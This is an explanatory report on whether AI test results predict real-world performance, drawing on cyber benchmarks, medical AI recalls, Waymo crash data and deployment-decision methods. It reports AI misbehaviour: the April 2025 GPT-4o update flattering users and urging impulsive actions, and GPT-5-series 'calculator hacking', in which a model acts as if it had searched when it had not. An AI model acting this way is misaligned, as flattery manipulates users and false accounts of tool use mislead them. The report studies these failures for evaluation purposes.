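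**Temperature** controls how random a model's choice of words is. At high temperatures Model E did worse, while Model F hardly changed, possibly because other settings already limited its randomness. A laboratory that tested only Model F would have concluded that temperature doesn't matter. The report's list of key findings and UK AISI's summary both have the two models the other way round.

Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Model E had reached the lower limit on 81% of its failed Cybench tasks, but it mostly used the extra tokens to repeat itself, so a model that runs out of tokens wouldn't necessarily succeed with more.

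This result doesn't apply to newer models. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that about 8% of cybersecurity tasks were solved only with more than 10 million tokens. However, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, UK AISI still limits some tests to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable. Testers can partly avoid choosing between a high limit and comparable results by running the test once with a high limit and recording how many tokens each success took. They can then calculate the score at any lower limit, as Seah and colleagues did.

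A keyword search found signs of technical faults in the test environment in 13% of Model E's failed Intercode attempts and 40% of Model F's. In one task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail.

Such faults could change a ranking. In one set of Intercode runs, Model E scored 67.5% and Model F 56.5%. If faults caused the same shares of failures, and all those attempts would otherwise have succeeded, the scores would rise to about 72% and 74%, putting Model F ahead. The assumption is extreme, because the tasks could still be solved by other routes and a keyword search is crude. But the example shows why testers should check that every task works before they compare models.

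The choice of benchmark mattered more than any of these settings. Model E scored 67.5% on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench, though both test hacking. Two laboratories that each measure "hacking ability" with their own tasks can't expect the same score, even if they agree on every setting.

### Common protocols

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a draft guide from January 2026. The guide covers choosing and running benchmarks, then analysing and reporting the results. In comments on the draft, researchers at Princeton University argued that accuracy isn't enough and that evaluators should make reliability an explicit objective.

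The network's guidance, published in July 2026, builds on the NIST draft. NAAIMES asks evaluators to grade all models by the same criteria but lets them vary the prompts and settings to suit the test's purpose. When a test is meant to find the most a model can do, a prompt that suits one model may put another at a disadvantage. NAAIMES also asks evaluators to record the model version, the hosting company, the settings and the version of the test software, and to keep full logs of the model's work and the judge's.

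To stop evaluators from tuning their prompts to the test, NAAIMES suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70% to 80% of the cases for adjustments and keeping 20% to 30% for the final score. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes the scores of small tests less precise. With the 156 tasks of the joint exercise, only 31 to 47 would remain for the score, and the margin of error could reach 14 to 18 points.

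The guidance leaves out most of the problems specific to testing agents, which the network plans to cover next. Singapore published a starter kit for agents in October 2026. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that testers using the kit should examine an agent's actions throughout a task, not just the final output. Singapore has also proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026).

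### Accredited testers

A protocol helps only if testers can follow it competently. In May 2026, Singapore announced a scheme to accredit testing firms. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, assessors check a firm's testing services against guidelines such as IMDA's Starter Kit and review its track record, finances and capacity. Accreditation is free, lasts 12 months and covers only specified kinds of testing. It doesn't guarantee that the systems a firm has tested are safe.

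The first five firms, announced in October, were AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*). At least four of them had already tested applications in Singapore's sandbox, according to the AI Verify Foundation.

The published criteria don't include a proficiency test, in which every laboratory examines the same item and an organiser compares the results. Such tests are common in the accreditation of medical and chemical laboratories. The foundation could give all five firms the same chatbot with 20 planted faults, then count the faults each firm finds and the false alarms it raises. Without a test like this, a buyer knows that a firm has shown competence but not whether another accredited firm would reach the same verdict.

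Other kinds of accreditation provide even less evidence about whether different laboratories reach the same result. The British accreditation body UKAS has accredited the standards organisation BSI to certify AI management systems, which concern how a company organises its work with AI, not how accurately anyone tests the product.

### Secret tests

Another laboratory can repeat a test exactly only if it has the test cases, but publishing them can help attackers or put the cases into future models' training data. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI safety institute, recommends openness by default, with exceptions for dangerous material, successful attack methods and part of every benchmark. Evaluators can share more with trusted bodies, such as other government institutes, and give developers the details they need to fix faults.

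This seems a reasonable compromise, because most of the information a reader needs to judge a result is safe to publish. An institute that tests a model's knowledge of biological weapons can keep the questions secret and still publish the number of questions, the settings, the token limit and how often the judge disagreed with experts. ISED also asks evaluators to describe how they built and checked a secret dataset, and to disclose any conflicts of interest.

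A second institute could run the same secret questions under a confidentiality agreement, which would reveal errors in the software or the grading. It could also write its own questions on the same subject. Scores on the two sets would probably differ, as they did on Cybench and Intercode, but if both sets ranked the same models as most dangerous, the conclusion would no longer depend on one institute's choice of questions. Both checks are worth paying for when a result could stop a release.

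## What happened after tested systems were deployed

Laboratories can agree on a test result that turns out to be a poor guide to how a system performs in use. To check this, somebody has to follow the system after deployment. Researchers have several ways of doing so:

- Outside validation: people independent of the developer measure the system's accuracy on their own cases and compare it with the developer's figures.
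- Recall records: researchers count how often manufacturers had to correct or withdraw products, and look for what those products have in common.
- Incident analysis: investigators reconstruct individual failures to find their causes.
- Comparison with a human baseline: researchers compare the system's failure rate with that of people doing the same work.

Much of the data comes from records that companies keep for regulators. Lin and colleagues warn that such records often can't be used to compare systems. A widely used product will tend to have more reported incidents than an obscure one, even if it's safer.

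### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model.

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model (0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect). In 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it flagged 18% of all stays. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in outside validations ranged from 0.47, no better than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's range.

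*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests several reasons for the discrepancy. The model used antibiotics as a predictor, but doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection. A model can therefore look accurate while flagging cases that doctors have already recognized. Epic had also compared the scores with outcome labels that weren't based on clinical criteria, and the model may have transferred poorly between hospitals.

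Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model and a clinical definition of sepsis, and it is trained on each hospital's own past patients. Wong and colleagues studied it over 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. Both versions scored the same patients, but only the new one triggered alerts.

| Second version | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
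|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The old version's AUC at these sites ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version did better at every site. Epic had told the researchers that its own tests gave 0.83 to 0.86, and this time the developer's figures were a reasonable guide.

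The AUC still leaves out much of what a hospital needs to know. At Michigan, about seven of every eight flagged patients did not develop sepsis, and using Emory's threshold of 37 there would catch far fewer than 60% of cases. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. Catching 60% of the remaining cases at Michigan means catching about 42% of all cases there.

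MetroHealth's higher AUC doesn't necessarily mean the model works better on comparable patients there. Half of its visits lasted less than about five hours, and sepsis is probably easier to distinguish from a minor injury than from another serious illness. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital validate the model locally. Despite the poor published results, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first version as of August 2025, according to Epic, while 95 used the second.

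### Recalls of medical devices

Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through 510(k) clearance. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains that a manufacturer need only show that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The existing product may have had little clinical testing, so gaps in evidence can pass from one device to the next.

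*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the American recall database and found recalls for 60 of them, or 6.3%. Those 60 devices had 182 recall events, because one device can have several recalls and a recall that covers several devices counts once for each. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the events. Although 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, only about 3% of the 950 devices had a recall that early.

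Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). Because recalls are rare, this means these devices were roughly 2.8 times as likely to be recalled. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of manufacturer, the period of clearance and the medical specialty. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Alternatively, large companies may find more faults because they sell more units and monitor them more closely.

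The analysis did not adjust for whether a device included hardware, which can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied a similar set of 903 devices and found that this matters a great deal:

| Devices | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| With a clinical performance study | 505 | 2.6% |
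| Without one | 218 | 7.8% |
| No information about a study | 180 | 7.2% |
| Software alone | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

If hardware were the whole explanation, about 57% of the devices without a study would have to include hardware, compared with 5% of those with one. That gap seems too large, but a smaller one could still explain part of the difference. After adjusting for hardware and other characteristics, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical radiology device with both software and hardware and no reported safety problems had a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely. Their statistical method pulls weak effects towards zero, so the true difference may be larger. On this evidence, clinical testing probably reduces the risk of recall, but by less than two-thirds.

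### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

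OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, before release, the new version generally scored well on the company's test datasets, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI trusted the positive results over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

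The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it measured something close to what the training had rewarded. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often rate agreeable answers highly, so a model trained to please them would also do well in the test. OpenAI thinks this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem.

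After the update, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would let behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a release. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and planned an optional early trial for some releases. OpenAI's account contains no test scores, so outsiders can't judge how strong the favourable evidence was. But it is more informative than most such accounts because it describes a warning the company overruled.

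### Test predictions and real traffic

OpenAI researchers later checked systematically whether tests predict behaviour in use (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next answer. An LLM judge then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the same judge graded the new model's real conversations. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

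The researchers compared these replays with one of OpenAI's usual tests, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They looked at kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate had risen or fallen by a factor of at least 1.5. Where both methods made a prediction, the replays correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%, which is close to chance. So a model that improves on difficult prompts may not have improved in ordinary use.

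Predicting the actual rates was harder. The predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. A simple guess that nothing will change from the previous model also benefits from this. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared the replays with both alternatives:

| Real change in rate | Replays beat the difficult prompts | Replays beat a guess of no change |
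|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 4 of 4 kinds | 8 of 11 kinds |
| Smaller | 2 of 5 kinds | 3 of 9 kinds |

Overall, the replays did not do significantly better than guessing that nothing would change. They were useful mainly when something had changed, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the two had matched perfectly.

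The researchers fixed the GPT-5.4 predictions before looking at the real results, but they had updated their method after the model's release. The study also left out business customers, conversations with attached files and use through other companies' software. It could also miss rare disasters, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

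Outsiders can use a weaker form of the method. In about 64% of comparisons, replaying conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024, correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more. A hospital could replay its own staff's past questions, which would probably be closer to its future use than WildChat is.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Their rate of crashes that caused serious injury or death was 95% lower than that of human drivers.

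Much depends on how the company calculates the human rate:

1. It takes police records of crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.
2. It counts the vehicles in crashes, not the crashes themselves. A typical crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's rate per vehicle with a human rate per crash would be unfair to Waymo.
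3. It raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, nobody reports to the police.
4. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since dense districts tend to have more crashes.

The third step affects the size of the reduction, but without it the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would still be 74%. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. The human rate also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is suitable for judging whether the cars reduce injuries overall, but not whether they drive better than a careful, sober person.

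In an independent comparison, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) read descriptions of Waymo's crashes and counted those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* puts Waymo's crash rate 68% below the human rate over about 50 million miles. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, although Collision Repair Mag notes that Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there during the study. IIHS's figures include less serious crashes that Waymo's 82% figure leaves out, so the results needn't match, but both analyses support the conclusion that the cars crash less often than people do on city streets.

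Neither analysis can show whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Waymo's total mileage is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a test would need if it had no deaths, but the company says it still hasn't driven far enough to compare fatal crashes separately.

Analyzing individual incidents can reveal causes that these rates don't show. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes in 2025. The crash that was most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off, which no test of the driving software would have predicted.

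### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, after years of driving on freeways without passengers. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that incidents in construction zones led to restrictions in May 2026. Waymo paused freeway rides, made changes and gradually resumed the service from late July. Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that Waymo had also recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June because they might drive into construction zones.

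The changes did not solve the problem. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Separately, a car in San Francisco tried to get around police vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company paused its freeway rides nationwide. It later issued two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles and concerned closed freeway lanes and failures to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

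This danger could not have been seen in the average safety figures. Their human baseline covers only surface streets, and Waymo says the November incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so they would not have counted as crashes anyway. Even three more injury crashes would have left the reduction at 82%. A better measure would be the share of closures the cars handled correctly, which requires counting every closure they encountered as well as those they entered.

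### Why the tests missed these failures

Some systems failed because their developers had tested them on the wrong population. This is probably part of why the first Epic model failed, since its accuracy varied so much between hospitals. A silent trial at each new hospital could have exposed the problem before the model sent any alerts.

Other faults, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy, involved properties that nobody had measured. Developers can add a test for such a fault once they know about it. To find unknown faults, somebody has to examine answers without a fixed list of what to look for. OpenAI's expert testers did this and noticed that something was wrong. Williams and colleagues also found that an automated search of replayed conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it.

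Another cause is that the system changes after the test. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so its older miles may be weak evidence about its current cars. Waymo replies that dividing the miles between versions would leave too few for a reliable comparison. At Waymo's average rate, a new version would have between three and four injury crashes, on average, in 5 million miles. A version twice as dangerous would have about seven, but a version of average safety would have seven or more about 5% of the time by chance. The company would struggle to tell the two versions apart by crash counts alone, and it relies on tests of each version before release.

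The way people use a system also changes. OpenAI acknowledged that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier, which made flattery more dangerous. Of the 43 recalled devices in the study by Ren and colleagues, 12 had reported problems with how people used them and 11 had reported software problems. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Changes in use can't be the only reason, because OpenAI also adjusted its models' instructions during that time.

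The freeway failures could have more than one of these causes. Waymo's original tests may have included too few closures, or the changes after May may have worked only for the kinds of closure the cars had already encountered.

### Systems that never reached users

Recall databases and crash records cover only deployed systems. Suppose developers test 100 products, of which 50 are sound and 50 are faulty. In use, 2% of the sound products and 40% of the faulty ones would cause a serious failure. The tests stop 45 of the faulty products and five of the sound ones. About three of the 50 products that go on sale will fail. The records will include those three failures but not the 18 that the tests prevented, so a reader may conclude that testing achieves little.

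The same selection affects the comparison of medical devices. A developer whose clinical study went badly may never have applied for clearance, in which case the cleared devices with a study are those whose studies went well enough. Their lower recall rate would then come partly from testing that kept bad products off the market rather than improved good ones. That is still a benefit of testing, but recall records can't show how large it is.

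Unreported faults are also missing from the record, which makes testing look more successful than it was. A hospital that never validates its sepsis model will not discover that the model misses most cases. Amsterdam tested its welfare model, abandoned it and let outsiders examine it, which is rare. If regulators routinely collected such results, researchers could compare systems abandoned after testing with those that were deployed.

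## How test results become a decision to deploy

A test can show that a chatbot makes a serious error in 0.5% of its answers, but somebody has to decide whether that rate is low enough. Amsterdam's officials made that kind of decision when they stopped the Smart Check project. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates the work into three steps. Testing produces data, evaluation compares the data with stated criteria, and decision-makers then weigh the evaluation alongside operational need, cost and schedule. These decision-makers usually work outside the test organisation.

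### Weighing different harms

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) identifies four choices that determine whether a model counts as accurate enough: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them, and where to set the pass mark. Its example is software for detecting melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Suppose two programs examine the same 10,000 people, of whom 100 have melanoma.

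| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed melanomas | 5 | 15 |
| Needless referrals | 900 | 300 |
| Accuracy | 91% | 97% |

Program B is more accurate, but Program A finds ten more melanomas and makes 600 more needless referrals. A is the better choice if missing one melanoma is worse than sending 60 healthy people to a specialist. Testing can't determine how many needless referrals are acceptable for each extra melanoma found, and some ethicists doubt that anyone can weigh a death against the efficiency of a health service. But the hospital makes this trade-off whichever program it buys, so it may as well state its reasons.

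A hospital that compares the software with doctors must still choose whether to measure it against the average doctor or the best one. The standard also depends on the software's role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that the software should outperform dermatologists if it replaces their yearly checks of high-risk patients. A lower standard may be enough if it only adds a check to ordinary visits to a family doctor.

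### Pass marks set in advance

The simplest method is to write down the pass marks before testing and deploy the system only if it meets them. This guards against the late changes that IMDA wants to prevent. The supplier also knows what to aim for, and an outsider can check the decision in minutes.

However, pass marks cover only the harms that somebody tests for, and OpenAI had no test for GPT-4o's sycophancy. The hospital also has to specify how it will account for uncertainty in the results. If a chatbot makes two serious errors in 250 answers, its measured error rate is 0.8%, but the upper 95% confidence limit is about 2.5%. With a pass mark of 1%, the chatbot passes if the hospital uses the measured rate but fails if it uses the upper limit.

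### Safety cases

A safety case, or assurance case, is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use. It contains claims about the system, evidence for each claim, and reasons why the evidence supports it. For example, a supplier might claim that a chatbot resists instructions hidden in referral letters, and offer as evidence that a red team failed to hijack it. The supplier would then have to explain why the red team's letters resemble those a real attacker would send, and why the result applies to the version the hospital will run.

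This method can combine evidence that a single score can't, such as a user trial and a check of the chatbot's permissions. It also makes missing evidence easier to spot. Its main weakness is that the author usually wants approval. A long, well-written document can hide a poor argument, and two competent reviewers may disagree about the same document.

Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that the weakest part of the process for AI agents is the argument that connects test results to a decision to deploy. They identified eight assumptions behind the usual methods, including that a system behaves repeatably and that old evidence remains valid. All eight are less reliable for agents. For instance, an agent that remembers earlier sessions may behave differently than it did when testers examined it last month, even if nobody has updated it.

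The review recommends that safety cases make narrower claims, such as that an agent will stay within enforced limits during a defined mission. It also recommends that the evidence expire under stated conditions and that a named person or body be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. This seems sensible, but the review covers testing methods and doesn't show that systems with such safety cases fail less often.

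### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer first gives the system to a few users and widens access only if the results meet stated conditions. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in an international statement of research priorities for AI safety, recommend such a gradual rollout, "as in clinical trials", for studying how AI affects mental health.

Suppose a hospital will withdraw a chatbot if it makes three serious errors in its first 1,000 answers. The hospital has an 88% chance of withdrawing it if the true rate of serious errors is 0.5%, and an 8% chance if the rate is 0.1%. But these figures assume that staff notice every error. If they notice half, the chance of withdrawing a chatbot with the 0.5% rate falls to 46%, so the hospital needs experts to check the answers systematically and can't rely on complaints.

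A staged release provides evidence from real use, including uses that nobody planned. But it also exposes real patients to the errors that trigger the stopping rule. The developer must be able to reverse the release, which rules out publishing a model's weights.

### One chatbot and three decisions

Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot that answers doctors' questions about treatment guidelines. It sets pass marks for four claims and requires the 95% confidence limit, not just the measured rate, to meet each one.

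| Claim | Pass mark | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Serious errors in under 1% of answers | One error in 900 real questions (upper limit 0.5%) |
| Secure | Attacks succeed in under 3% of scenarios | No successes in 150 scenarios (upper limit 2%) |
| Fair | Serious errors in under 1% of answers about patients over 75, and of answers about pregnant patients | No errors in 310 questions about patients over 75 (upper limit just under 1%) or in 40 about pregnant patients (upper limit about 7%) |
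| Safely used | Doctors reject over 90% of wrong answers | 190 of 200 doctors rejected a wrong answer that testers had planted (lower limit 91%) |

The gap is in the evidence on pregnant patients, for whom many drugs are unsafe. The three methods would lead to different decisions:

- **Pass marks:** The hospital rejects the chatbot for now. It needs about 260 more questions about pregnant patients, with no serious errors. Had it applied its pass marks to the measured rates, it would have approved the chatbot for everyone.
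- **Safety case:** The hospital approves the chatbot for patients who aren't pregnant. This adds a new claim, that the software blocks questions about pregnant patients, which needs its own test because a patient's record may not mention an early pregnancy.
- **Staged release:** The hospital starts with one ward, where a pharmacist checks every answer about a pregnant patient before the doctor sees it. One serious error in this group stops the trial, and 260 correct answers allow the next stage.

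The safety case probably leads to the best decision here, because most patients can benefit while the hospital collects the missing evidence. It would be less useful if that evidence concerned patients the software couldn't identify, such as those with an undiagnosed disease. The hospital could also combine the methods by approving the narrower use and then running a staged release for pregnant patients.

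### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act combines pass marks with judgement. *Article 9*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires suppliers of high-risk systems to test them before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. The risk that remains after safeguards must be "judged to be acceptable". Suppliers must also keep reviewing the risks after the system goes on sale.

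High-risk systems include those for listed uses, such as education, law enforcement and public services, and certain products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as MRI scanners. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that the Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no number. Suppliers must use their technical documentation to justify their metrics and report the expected accuracy for relevant groups of people.

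These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national arrangements for checking compliance.

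The standards turn the Act's general requirements into procedures that a supplier can follow. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, lists it in the Official Journal. Suppliers that follow a listed standard are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, but they may show compliance in other ways.

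Only one of the standards in the table is finished:

| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | In force since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026, with publication listed for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Still being drafted in January 2026 |

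The dates come from Digital Policy Alert, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues. The first standard covers how a supplier organises and documents its work, not how many errors are acceptable. CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies that write the standards, announced in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that it "changes everything", which seems premature. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect even the accuracy standard to leave the acceptable number of errors to suppliers and, ultimately, to the authorities that enforce the Act.

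Choices about acceptable harm could still enter the standards through technical details, which is a good reason to let the public see how committees write the standards. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission in November for more openness.

Most suppliers of systems for the listed uses will check their own compliance. The European Commission's *Article 43* makes an exception for biometrics, such as face recognition. Suppliers of these systems may check their own compliance only if they fully apply listed standards or equivalent EU specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. A model like Amsterdam's would probably fall under public services, so its supplier could check it itself.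 The Commission can extend outside checks to more uses if self-assessment works badly and notified bodies have enough capacity.

Existing product law determines who assesses AI in products. Under the amended rules, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), manufacturers needn't hire an outside assessor merely because a product contains high-risk AI. Any high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, unless the supplier specified the change in the original assessment.

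### A trial of outside assessment

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University designed for outside assessors. It is meant to cover both how an organisation builds a system and how well the system works, from the first idea to monitoring after deployment. The method has four parts: a chart of who is responsible for what, interview questions, a grading table and a report template.

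The assessor interviews managers, designers, developers, users and people the system affects, and collects data, code and documents. The assessor then grades the process and the results at each stage on a four-point scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The report gives the whole system one of four ratings, one of which is for cases where the assessor had too little access to judge it.

Kim and colleagues tried the method on two systems. They interviewed four people about a private firm's tool for tagging business documents, revised the method, and then interviewed seven people about a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They also asked six experts for their opinions of the method.

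According to the interviews, the firm had built the tagging tool partly because managers wanted to show that they were doing something with AI. It had not properly consulted the intended users, who responded poorly to the tool, and it never deployed it. At the housing agency, a user wanted to know how the tool affected people but had no way to find out. Kim and colleagues conclude that assessment is most valuable early, before an organisation has spent money on the wrong product and before the people who made the decisions have left.

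Most of the experts found the method comprehensive and thought that experienced assessors could learn it easily. Some non-technical staff struggled with the questions, and one doubted that people in need of housing would understand them at all. One expert found the method too general, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. A third could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to an outside assessment.

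The trial gives only limited support for the method. Kim and colleagues collected no data on how well either system performed, so they tested the assessment of the process but not of the results. The problems they report came from people who already knew about them, so the trial doesn't show whether an assessor would find faults that nobody inside had noticed. The accounting firm PwC, whose Singapore branch is an accredited AI tester, helped fund the research.

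A British government framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, is mainly for teams that build or buy AI for public services. These teams set performance targets during planning and test a system more thoroughly if it could do more harm. Senior officials then decide whether to go ahead. High-risk systems may need an external audit, but the framework is "not a checklist", and departments can adapt it. This makes it easier to use than the Carnegie Mellon method, which depends on an organisation giving outsiders access. But two departments could set different standards for similar systems, and the official who approves a project may also want it to succeed.

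### Who should do the testing

Developers are, in practical terms, best placed to test their own systems because they have full access, understand the product and can fix a fault the same day. Outsiders who arrive shortly before release may find the same fault when it is much more expensive to fix. But developers also benefit when their system passes, and if they set the pass mark too, buyers have little protection against the developers' wishful thinking.

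Commercial testers are more independent and have experience with many products. Suppliers usually pay them, which spares taxpayers the cost and lets testing expand with demand. But suppliers may choose lenient testers, and testers may become lenient to attract customers. This could happen under the AI Act, because suppliers that need a notified body can generally choose any one.

For some systems, including those a company builds on its own general-purpose model, the amended Act has the Commission choose the notified body that carries out any required outside assessment. The Commission can withdraw the work if the body does it poorly. The supplier pays the body directly. This seems better than letting the supplier choose, since the power to choose the tester probably creates more pressure to be lenient than the payment does.

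Public testers don't depend on suppliers for income, and they can use secret information about threats. But they have limited staff and may face political pressure to approve a national company's product. They may also have too little access, as when the British and American institutes could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3. Bengio and colleagues call for secure access for independent testers. Until public testers have it, they could adopt the Carnegie Mellon rating for inadequate access, so that nobody mistakes an incomplete test for a pass.
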